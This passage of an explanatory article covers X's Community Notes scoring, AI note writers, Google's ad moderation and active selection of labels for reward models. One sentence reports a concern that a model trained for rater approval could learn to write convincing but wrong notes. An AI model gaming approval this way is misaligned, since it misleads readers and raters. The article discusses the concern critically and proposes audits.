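In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them. Other contributors rate the notes, and software uses the ratings to decide which notes everyone sees. The programme began as a pilot in January 2021, when X was called Twitter. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar scheme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

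Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes too, but only people can rate them. Tens of thousands of volunteers now review AI output this way. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can check the results.

### From draft to display

Suppose a user posts a six-year-old photograph of a flooded airport and says it was taken this morning. A volunteer who recognises the picture can write a note immediately, but AI writers have to wait until X lists the post for them. X does this when readers request a note or show doubt in other ways, such as asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true.

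An AI writer then searches for the original photograph and submits a note linking to it. Raters see a label saying AI wrote the note. They mark the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as unreliable sources or biased language.

Every note starts as "needs more ratings". If the software finds enough agreement among people who usually disagree, the note becomes "helpful" and appears under the post. It can also become "not helpful". Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), from the team that runs the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to become helpful and five to become not helpful. Ratings continue after that, and a note on display can lose its helpful status and later regain it (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026).

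### What extra reviewers add

Suppose each reviewer judges notes correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three reviewers is then right 89.6% of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.8³, or 51.2%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%). Five reviewers would reach 94.2% and seven 96.7%, so each extra pair adds less than the one before.

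Voting works because reviewers who make different mistakes can outvote each other. Suppose that one note in ten relies on a forgery good enough to fool every reviewer, and that each reviewer is right about 88.9% of the other notes. Each reviewer is then right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right only 86.9% of the time. Even a thousand reviewers couldn't get above 90%, because they would all be wrong about the forgeries.

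Political bias can do more damage because it can make a reviewer wrong more often than right. If a note embarrasses the party that three raters support, each might have only a 40% chance of judging it correctly. Their majority vote would then be right 35.2% of the time, and adding more raters from the same party would lower that further. The result of a simple vote on X would also depend on which party had more supporters among the volunteers.

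### The scoring rule

X's software therefore tries to separate how good a note is from how well it suits one side. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula for predicting how a person will rate a note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The first term, μ, is the overall mean. The rater term, i_u, is higher for people who rate most notes helpful. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n, which raises the prediction when the two match and lowers it when they are opposed. The note term, i_n, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's score.

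The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from the ratings alone, by finding the values that best fit all of them. People who rate the same notes alike get similar values. In practice, negative values correspond to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

In an invented example, 70 raters lean left, with a viewpoint of −1, and 30 lean right, with a viewpoint of +1. The overall mean is 0.2 and the rater terms are zero. X's basic threshold for showing a note has long been a score of 0.40.

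| | Left: helpful | Right: helpful | All: helpful | Note viewpoint | Score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | −0.5 | 0.30 | No |
| Note B | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |

A simple vote can't distinguish between these notes, since 70% of raters found each one helpful. The formula attributes part of note A's support to its viewpoint. It predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0 for a right-leaning rater. Note B appeals equally to both groups, so all of its support above the mean counts toward its score.

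The real software also pulls every note's score towards zero, and it takes many ratings to overcome that pull. A note with only three ratings will therefore score low, even if all three are enthusiastic.

X has added other rules to the formula. X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the official documentation, describes how the software runs several versions of the model, each on a different slice of the ratings, and reconciles their results. One version covers countries where the programme is well established, and others cover particular topics. A note needs a higher score if raters who would not normally be expected to call it incorrect do so. The revision also added a quicker way to reject bad notes. A note is marked "not helpful" if at least three raters on each side have rated it, its average rating is 0.4 or less on both sides, and the mean of those two averages is 0.3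 or less.

### What shown notes achieve

Miller and colleagues summarise earlier research on whether notes are accurate and effective. Allen and colleagues studied notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97% to be entirely accurate. That is a good result, but the subject has plenty of authoritative sources, and the study appeared before X allowed AI to write notes.

Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. They followed posts for which someone had proposed a note, and compared the spread of each post that displayed a note with that of a weighted mix of similar posts that didn't. According to X's slide deck *コミュニティノートのアップデート*, the sample was 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, and X has since let users request notes and made other changes. A separate study by Chuai and colleagues found a 62% reduction in spread and roughly double the odds that the author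 would delete the post.

Notes can have these effects only if people see them. In June 2026, X's own AI writer got a note shown on about 9% of the posts it wrote about. It produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, which implies that about 7% of all proposed notes were shown by the end of the month.

Some notes remain undecided because too few people rate them. Of the notes that still needed more ratings, 54% had fewer than ten. But more ratings wouldn't settle all the others. Among human-written notes that had reached ten ratings or received a verdict, 10.4% were rated helpful, 9.0% were rated not helpful and about 81% remained undecided.

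### AI note writers

Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people and language models should both write notes while only people rate them. They argued that users trust Community Notes because of who rates the notes, so who drafts them matters less. Three of the paper's authors worked on Community Notes at X, which admitted the first AI writer that September. The paper sets out a design and a research agenda but doesn't test the design.

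Li and Bakker ran the first field test, from November 2025 to January 2026. Their system used one model to search for evidence and another to decide whether a note was needed and, if so, write it. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI notes were at a disadvantage because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. On posts with both types, 66% of the human notes came first. The median AI note therefore got 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note.

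Individual ratings favoured the AI's notes over human notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was 0.098 among neutral raters, 0.095 among left-leaning raters and only about 0.012 among right-leaning raters, though Li and Bakker describe it as extending across the political spectrum. The small advantage among right-leaning raters matters because a note on X needs support from both sides.

They also recalculated scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still scored higher (0.21 against 0.18), although the difference in how many would be shown was not statistically significant. Raters were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources and less likely to call them biased. They marked AI and human notes "incorrect" about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%), so the AI's advantage seems to come more from tone and sourcing than from accuracy.

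The AI's most distinctive fault was writing unnecessary notes. Raters marked the note as not needed in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Often the AI had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim.

By June 2026, X's own system, the Community Writer, dominated the programme. It gets drafts from two versions of Grok, one of which X trained on past notes and ratings, and uses other models to reject drafts that raters probably won't like. Miller and colleagues report that on posts where both it and another writer proposed notes, its surviving note came first 60% of the time. AI writers had largely overcome the late start that handicapped Li and Bakker's system.

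Miller and colleagues say that AI writing adds to what people contribute, and some of their figures support this. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by an AI. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. But if the Community Writer still produced 52% of those notes in September 2026, all other writers together produced about 89% (0.48 × 1.86) of what human writers alone had produced a year earlier. Those other writers include AI systems, so human writers' output of shown notes probably fell by more than a tenth. The dates of these figures don't match exactly, and AI may not have caused the fall, but Li and colleagues had warned that people might lose interest in writing notes once machines wrote most of them.

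Relying on a single writer also makes mistakes more likely to repeat, as with Meta's moderation models. Indicator, which tracks the AI share of notes in its *AI Community Notes tracker*, reported in May 2026 that eight bots were writing half of the notes. Renée DiResta, who describes building her own AI writer in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, says X runs the six dominant AI writers. If all six tend to make the same error, it can appear in hundreds of notes.

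Raters may not catch such an error. The scoring rule removes support that depends on a note's political viewpoint, but a false claim that sounds plausible to both sides still gets a high score, like the forgery that fooled every reviewer in the earlier example. Li and colleagues worried that a model trained to win approval could learn to write neutral-sounding, well-referenced notes that are wrong. Miller and colleagues measure how often raters approve the Community Writer's notes, but approval rates can't show whether this is happening. Experts could find out by auditing a random sample of the AI notes shown on X.

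### Notes on divisive subjects

The scoring rule cannot distinguish a partisan note from an accurate note that one side refuses to accept. In the invented example, even if note A correctly described an election result, it would stay hidden until at least a fifth of right-leaning raters found it helpful.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined 1.9 million notes from 13 countries and concluded that the design leaves polarising content under-moderated. ISD, a group that studies extremism and disinformation, analysed about 27,000 notes in *The trust consensus paradox* and found that fewer than half concerned hard news. Politics and conflict accounted for 22% and health for 8%.

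DiResta's bot drafts notes on rumours about American elections, and she approves each one before it goes to raters. She found that a note could be accurate and neutral and still not be shown. Facts were also hard to find. A bot can check a polling station's closing time on an official website, but a rumour about a video of a ballot worker may concern something that happened an hour ago, before any reliable source has described it.

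The AI writers' filters could widen this gap. The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and skips most of the rest. In the largest list of posts available to AI writers, this filter discarded about a quarter of the posts that eventually displayed a human-written note, though the writer may reconsider some of them if more users request a note. A filter that predicts agreement will favour posts with old photographs over posts about disputed policies. Park and colleagues' review queue had the same weakness, because it favoured easy corrections.

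One proposed remedy is to find wording that both sides can accept. De and colleagues' Supernotes system uses AI to combine several proposed notes into one. They tested it offline with recruited participants, so the results don't show what X's own raters would do. X has tried changing how notes are scored. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) describes a pilot of a different scoring model, begun in November 2025, that shows the extra notes to a random group of users. X said the change could surface many more helpful notes. A looser rule would also let through more notes that only one side likes, so a fair test would have to count those too.

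### Delay

A note can't undo the sharing that happened before it appeared. Suppose a post gets 80% of its reposts before the note appears. If the note cuts the remaining reposts by 46%, as in Slaughter and colleagues' study, it prevents about 9% of the total. If it appeared when the post had only 20% of its reposts, it would prevent about 37%.

The delays can be long. The comments to the Oversight Board include a case study of false claims about a hurricane. Only 10% of the sampled claims got a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours on average to appear. By then, people in the storm's path would have had to decide whether to leave.

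X has tried to reduce the delay by giving AI writers posts earlier. In June 2026, posts on the shortest list, which requires several explicit requests for a note, had a median age of about ten hours. The longest list accepts weaker signs of doubt. Its posts had a median age of about three hours, and a tenth arrived within nine minutes. The longest list is also 57 times the size of the shortest, so an AI writer needs a good filter to avoid flooding raters with useless notes.

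It is less clear how much earlier readers see the notes. The Community Writer's shown notes got about 13% more views each than other shown notes, and Miller and colleagues attribute this to speed. But the system selects posts partly by how much attention they are getting, and that alone would increase views. Writing is also only part of the delay, because notes still need ratings from people on both sides before they are shown.

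Another attempt to save time is Collaborative Notes, which X launched in February 2026. A user requests a note, Grok drafts it, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok uses their feedback to revise it. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* describes the speed as a benefit but the choice of Grok as a concern, because Grok has given false information about the Holocaust and about a terrorist attack in France. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the feedback improves the notes and whether they are more helpful than those from existing workflows.

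### Coordinated rating

A small group can exploit the need for agreement by pretending to disagree. Note B in the example had support from 21 of 30 right-leaning raters. If 13 more people with right-leaning records rate it not helpful, support on that side falls to 49%, the note's score drops just below 0.40 and X hides it. Those 13 people make up less than an eighth of all the raters. Under a simple majority rule, it would take 40 hostile votes to hide the note.

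*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that bad raters making up 5% to 20% of the total could suppress helpful notes they targeted. The algorithm also suppressed many helpful notes without an attack. The researchers specified how the simulated raters behaved, so the results show that an attack is possible but not how often one succeeds.

People have tried to sway note ratings by organizing their followers. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note correcting a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, which gained "helpful" status about three hours after the original post. The claim's poster, known as Shadow of Ezra, then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note not helpful. About a day later, it had lost its status. The Tow Center,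 a journalism research group, found at least 20 other cases in which that channel or another one urged followers to rate notes. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, although ordinary raters could also have changed the result.

The formula offers some protection against manipulation. People who reject everything get a low rater term, which explains part of their hostile ratings, so those ratings lower the note's score less. Attackers who rate normally most of the time are harder to spot. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) object in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives every rater equal influence. They propose taking raters' quality into account, which should make manipulation harder and reduce the number of ratings a note needs. Other researchers tested a related method on past Community Notes data. It gave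 more weight to consistent raters and predicted unseen ratings better. But attackers would adapt to a new rule once X published it, and past data can't show how well the rule would then work.

### More notes than raters can handle

AI writers can easily produce more notes, but the number of volunteers rating them doesn't grow to match. Suppose writers propose 1,000 notes a day and volunteers give 20,000 ratings, or 20 per note. If AI raises the number of notes to 3,000 and the number of ratings stays the same, the average falls below seven. Many good notes would then never reach the ten ratings they need, even if the AI notes were as good as those written by people.

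X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, with higher limits for writers whose notes raters approve. The Community Writer also withdraws its own weak notes. Every minute, a model uses the ratings so far, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, to estimate whether a note could still be approved. It can delete a note after five ratings, or after three or four if its confidence is very high.

By X's figures, this saves a lot of work. The Community Writer used 22% of all ratings to produce 52% of the notes shown. Everyone else's notes used nearly four times as many ratings for each note shown. The comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because the machine also avoids posts that are unlikely to produce agreement, while people can write about anything.

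Deleting a note early risks losing one that most raters would have found helpful. If 60% of raters would find a note helpful, there is a 6.4% chance that the first three will all reject it. X's model uses more information than that, and Miller and colleagues found that its predictions improve as ratings accumulate. But once the model deletes a note, nobody can rate it again, so the public record can't show whether its ratings would have improved. X could measure the model's mistakes by leaving up a random sample of the notes that it selects for deletion.

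Li and colleagues suggested two other ways to use volunteers' time more efficiently, but did not test them in their paper. The first is to reuse an approved note when the same claim appears in another post. One set of ratings could then cover hundreds of copies, but a bad match could attach a correction to a joke about the claim. The second is to have one AI argue against a proposed note and another defend it, so that a rater can judge the arguments without researching the subject from scratch. This could, however, expose raters to the automation bias seen in the mammography experiments.

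## Training models from few human labels

Google already applies one review decision to many near-identical advertisements, as researchers have proposed for Community Notes. It has also used a few hundred expert labels, instead of 100,000 from crowdworkers, to train models to recognise bad ads. Chatbot developers similarly want to use fewer human comparisons to teach a model which answers people prefer, but the evidence that careful selection works better than random choice is weaker there.

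### Review one ad, copy the verdict

Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, describe how Google searched 400 million image ads, collected over 30 days, for nudity and other sexual content that its rules restrict. A language model that can also read images was accurate enough, but running it on every ad would have cost too much. Google therefore rationed the model's attention as other organisations ration a person's:

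1. Software picks out ads that resemble known violations, come from accounts with past violations or get a high score from a cheaper model.
2. It drops duplicates, inactive ads and images that already have a label.
3. It groups similar images into clusters and chooses one representative of each.
4. The language model judges the representative, using a prompt that policy experts wrote and tested on a small labelled set.
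5. Software copies the verdict to near-identical ads, including new ones as they arrive.
6. The labelled images join the known examples that step 1 uses in the next round.

Fewer than 400,000 images, or 0.1%, reached the language model. The system labelled about twice as many images as an older model, with higher precision, and helped prevent more than 15% of the views that image ads breaking this rule would have received.

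Copying only doubled the number of ads labelled as violations, so most of the thousandfold saving came from the earlier steps. An ad the filter skips gets no label from the language model, not even a copied one. The system will therefore miss a new kind of violation if it comes from an account with a clean record and the cheaper model gives it a low score.

### How one wrong verdict spreads

Suppose 10,000 ads fall into 100 clusters. The largest contains 2,000 near-identical swimwear ads, and the others contain about 81 ads each. The reviewer, human or model, gets 5% of verdicts wrong, and the mistakes are independent.

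| | Verdicts needed | Wrong ads on average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every ad | 10,000 | 500 | 22 |
| Review one per cluster and copy | 100 | 500 | 470 |

Copying labels doesn't change the average number of mistakes, but it makes the actual number far less predictable. The reviewer has a one-in-20 chance of misjudging the representative swimwear ad, and if that happens, all 2,000 ads get the wrong label.

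The table's figures apply only if every ad in a cluster deserves the same verdict. If 3% of the ads in each cluster deserve a different verdict from their representative, the average number of ads judged wrongly rises to about 770. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Qiao and colleagues found that measures combining different kinds of data, such as images and text, worked better than those based on one kind.

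The last step can compound a mistake. If the model wrongly labels the swimwear ads as violations, the filter will select more ads like them, and the model is likely to mislabel those too. Qiao and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

Large clusters deserve more checking because a wrong verdict does more harm when more ads inherit it. A second opinion on the swimwear representative protects about 25 times as many ads as a second opinion on an average one. If the swimwear verdict were wrong, a fifth of all the ads would have the wrong label, so a random audit would find the mistake quickly. A mistake in a cluster of five ads would be much harder to find.

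Google now relies on automated review at a much larger scale. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* reports that by the end of 2025 the company reviewed most Responsive Search Ads instantly, which left its experts more time for complex cases. According to the trade site PPC Land, Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads that year, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. That percentage covers only the ads Google caught, so it doesn't show how many bad ads Google missed.

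### Google's boundary-labelling loop

A classifier for bad ads needs new training data whenever the rules change or advertisers invent a new trick. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google reduces the number of labels it needs for this. Suppose the aim is to detect clickbait:

1. A language model that has had no training on the task gets a description of clickbait and labels a large pool of ads. Fewer than 1% of them really are clickbait, and the model misses many of those.
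2. Software clusters the ads labelled clickbait and, separately, the ads labelled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model is probably confused.
3. In each overlap, software finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels, and sends them to experts.
4. If there are too many pairs, it gives priority to those that cover more of the pool.
5. Google splits the experts' labels at random into a training set and a test set, and retrains the model on the first.
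6. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The loop looks for confusing items, as uncertainty sampling does, whereas the continuous active learning that lawyers use looks for likely hits. Step 4 keeps the loop from using its whole budget on one group of similar confusing items. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026), a later and more general treatment of this balance by Google researchers, presents an algorithm with mathematical guarantees for choosing data that is both varied and useful.

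### Cohen's kappa

Even policy experts disagree about clickbait, so Google doesn't treat any one label as the truth. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Krause and Chang note that people generally regard values above 0.4 as acceptable and values above 0.8 as exceptionally good.

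Suppose two raters each flag 50 of 1,000 ads.

| | B flags | B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A clears | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A and B agree on 960 of the 1,000 ads, or 96%. But two people who each flagged 5% of ads at random would agree 90.5% of the time, because both would clear 90.25% of the ads and both would flag 0.25%. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.58. Kappa is a fairer summary than the 96%, since B flagged just 30 of the 50 ads that A flagged. A rater who cleared every ad would agree with A 95% of the time and have a kappa of zero.

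Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If both raters flagged 40% of the ads, the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92. Comparing kappas from sets with different shares of violations is therefore risky.

### From 100,000 labels to under 500

Krause and Chang tested the loop on two small versions of Google's Gemini model and two tasks, one harder than the other. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task. The loop used about 450 training examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one. The table gives each model's kappa with the experts.

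| Model size and task | Crowdsourced labels | Selected expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The smaller model matched its earlier performance with far fewer labels but hardly improved on it. The larger one improved by 56% and 65%. These are relative increases in kappa, and the gains in raw agreement are smaller. About 40% of the selected ads were violations. If the larger model and the experts each flagged that share on the easier task, their agreement would rise from about 69% to 79%, compared with 91% among the experts. All the models stopped improving before they reached the experts' level.

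Krause and Chang describe the saving in labels as three orders of magnitude, but going from 100,000 labels to 450 or 250 is roughly a 220- to 400-fold reduction. The "10,000x" in their title refers to larger models that Google runs in production, for which they claim savings of up to four orders of magnitude but give no figures. The saving in human effort is smaller still, because the easier task also needed about 250 test examples and pairs of experts rated the ads, which brought the total to roughly 1,400 expert judgments. Each expert judgment also probably cost more than a crowd worker's.

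The experiment also changed several things at once. The expert labels were more reliable than the crowd's, which agreed with the experts' at a kappa of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. The share of violations in the training data rose from about 5% to 40%. To isolate the effect of selection, Google would have had to train a model on a few hundred random ads labeled by experts.

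A model trained on 450 random ads would probably have done badly. Fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait, so the sample would contain at most four or five examples, the same problem Cormack and Grossman had with random seed sets. Selecting which items to label helps most when the target is rare. The size of Google's improvement is less certain, partly because the test ads came from the same confusing regions as the training ads, and a model can improve on borderline cases without improving as much on ordinary traffic.

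Krause and Chang say that experts must agree with each other at a kappa above 0.8 for the method to beat crowdsourced labels reliably. On the harder task their kappa was 0.78 and the larger model still improved, so 0.8 is evidently not a sharp cut-off. But a company can't get these results by sending the selected ads to the cheapest available raters.

### Choosing which answers people compare

No policy can specify exactly what makes one chatbot answer better than another, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

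Reward models generally rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the scores of answers A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses A over B is 73%. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same result because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

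A prediction of 50% can mean that people are split or that the model is uncertain about their preferences. A single reward model can't tell which, but several trained together can. In this invented example, four reward models predict the chance that a person will prefer the first answer.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good poems | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
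| Two views of a legal question | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A right and a wrong sum | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Uncertainty sampling based on the average would rank the first two pairs equally. Selection by disagreement would choose the second, because a person's choice there would show that some of the models are wrong, while a choice between the poems would add little to their training.

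*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with ten small reward models. For each prompt, a language model wrote 100 answers, and a rule called infomax selected the pair on which the reward models' predictions varied most. Infomax did well early on but later fell far behind another rule, double Thompson sampling. That rule picks a reward model at random and takes the answer it scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different answer. People therefore compare two answers that each have a chance of being the best, whereas infomax may use labels to find out which of two bad answers is worse. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000.

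However, the raters were simulated by a larger reward model, trained on real human preferences, which also judged the final answers. The model predicted real people's choices correctly about 75% of the time. The researchers built in some disagreement, so two simulated verdicts on the same pair matched only 62% of the time on average, about as often as two people's would if opinion were split three to one. But the simulation didn't include the mistakes people might make when they get tired or skim a long answer.

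### The claimed thousandfold saving

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up from the same group, used a nine-billion-parameter language model and 100 reward models that shared most of their network. The language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the software again chose the pair on which the reward models disagreed most. For a prompt about whether a remark on water in vegetables was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

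With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method performed as well as ordinary training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also predict that with a million labels it would match ordinary training with a billion, but they got this by extending fitted curves well beyond the data. A billion labels is about 5,000 times more than they could test with their 200,000 training prompts. The raters were again simulated.

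Even the tenfold saving comes only partly from selection. In the ordinary method, the original model writes all the answers before training starts. In the new method, the language model and the reward model both update after every 64 choices, so people compare answers from an improving model. Asghari and colleagues found that updating this way gave large gains over the ordinary method even when pairs were chosen at random, and selection added more.

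Uncertainty estimates are unreliable when there are few labels. Zhang (2026) warns in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model can therefore give up too early on kinds of answer that people might have liked. Zhang's method uses past preference data to identify neglected kinds of answer and encourage the model to try them. It outperformed rival methods on the benchmarks tested.

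### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

Instead of choosing a few pairs and ignoring the rest, a team can have a model label most of them and ask people about those it probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a project at Microsoft, do this in five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, picks the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those picks.
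3. For each pair, software subtracts the score of the rejected answer from the score of the chosen one. A large positive result means that the reward model agrees strongly with GPT-4o.
4. Software keeps the labels with strong agreement and reverses those with strong disagreement. People label a batch of the doubtful pairs in between.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the most trusted of GPT-4o's, and the process repeats from step 3.

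The reward model can find GPT-4o's mistakes even though it was trained on them, if the mistakes are scattered. When GPT-4o usually picks accurate summaries but picks a few inaccurate ones, the reward model learns the general pattern and gives those few low scores.

The researchers tried this on 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The win rate in the table is how often another AI model preferred the trained model's output to that of the same model before preference training.

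| | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that people labelled | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy with GPT-4o alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy with targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

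Xu and colleagues suggest that using 6% of the human labels could work better than using all of them because their method leaves out noisy examples that full human labelling keeps.

However, Xu and colleagues had changed some of the human labels before the experiment. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, reversed those it disagreed with (25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels), and treated the result as correct. They had some reason to do this, since a chatbot trained on the altered labels had a higher win rate than one trained on the originals (55.7% against 51.0%). But they acknowledge that the errors they removed tend to fall among the same doubtful pairs that the method sends to people. Real annotators would make some of those errors again, so a real project would probably need more than 6% or 7%.

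Besides choosing the right pairs for people to label, the full method counts each human label four times in training and leaves out many of GPT-4o's less certain labels. Without those two measures, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on the chatbot data only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The corrections had little effect because the mistakes remaining in the training data far outnumbered them.

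### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random choice on four models of up to seven billion parameters. The study used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. The active method picked the prompts on which the chatbot was least certain what to write, then chose the pairs of answers to those prompts between which the chatbot showed the strongest preference. AI judges supplied the labels.

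Active selection did not meaningfully improve win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The extra computing time might be justified if it saved expensive human labels, but it didn't. Oh and colleagues suggest that the chatbots had already learned so much before this stage that almost any sample of their answers could provide the little steering they still needed.

Gemma-2B occasionally collapsed when trained on randomly chosen pairs for harmlessness, and its average score on general tests fell by 10 to 12 points. With active selection, the score barely changed. The differences were much smaller for stronger models. With the weakest judge, win rates could pass 90% while general ability dropped by more than ten points, so a team that tracked only the win rate could mistake a damaged model for a better one.

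These results conflict less with those of Asghari and colleagues than they seem to. Oh and colleagues' random baseline already compares answers from the current model, and using such answers accounts for part of the gain in Asghari and colleagues' study. Oh and colleagues' active method also selects pairs where one model shows a strong preference, rather than pairs on which several models disagree, so its labels may often confirm what the chatbot has already learned. They tested only that method, and neither study used human raters. For now, a team has good reason to collect comparisons of its current model's answers, and should test disagreement-based selection against random pairs before adopting it.

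A signal from inside the model doesn't necessarily identify useful examples either. In *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) used models' internal activations to choose worked examples for a prompt. Their measures never correlated above 0.33 with the quality of the examples or the results, and they advise against the method. Wang had some success using activations to pick answers for review, but that involved finding probable mistakes rather than helpful examples.

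### Noisy and unlearnable examples

Items near a model's decision boundary are often hard for people too. Suppose raters are right about 95% of ordinary ads but only 65% of borderline ones. If three raters vote on each borderline ad, the majority is right 72% of the time, at three times the cost. Reaching 95% would take nearly 30 independent raters per ad. Selecting borderline items can therefore reduce the number of items to label while raising the number of judgments each one needs.

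Some items stay uncertain however many labels they get. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested active learning on models that answer questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, a wide range of methods did no better than random selection. The methods kept choosing groups of questions that the models couldn't learn to answer, such as those that required reading text in the picture or knowing facts from outside it. Active learning became more efficient when the researchers removed some of these questions.

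Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 questions are unlearnable and the model remains least sure about them. Two rounds of labeling the 500 questions it is least sure about could then use all 1,000 labels on unlearnable questions. A random sample of 1,000 questions would include only about 100 of them.

Adding some randomness to the selection can help. Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM on a Budget*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, point out that uncertainty sampling can get stuck in one noisy region of the decision boundary. Their software draws items at random and keeps each one with a probability equal to the model's uncertainty score, so an item scoring 0.1 still has a 10% chance of being kept. This needed up to 80% fewer labels than random sampling. But the labels came from a language model and were used to train small text classifiers, so the result doesn't show how well the method works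 when human labelers disagree.

### Confident errors that nobody labels

None of these methods is good at finding mistakes that the model makes consistently. If Google's first model labels every ad for a new investment scam as benign, the scam ads form a cluster that overlaps no cluster of violations, and experts never see them. Reward models that share most of their network can all prefer the same wrong response in a pair, and because they don't disagree, the pair stays unlabelled. In Xu and colleagues' method, if GPT-4o makes the same mistake every time, the reward model learns it as a strong pattern and the software treats those labels as reliable.

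Xu and colleagues ask people to check a few of the trusted labels, less than 0.1% of the dataset. This is enough to discover that GPT-4o has misunderstood the whole task, but not to find a rare, specific mistake.

A team can reserve part of its budget for random items. Suppose it labels 500 items per round, 50 of them random, and the scam makes up 2% of the pool. One round has a 64% chance of including at least one scam ad. After six rounds, the team should have found about six, and the chance of having found none is about 0.2%. If the scam made up only 0.02% of the pool, the team would most likely find none in six rounds, and someone would have to search for it deliberately.

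### Labels chosen for another model

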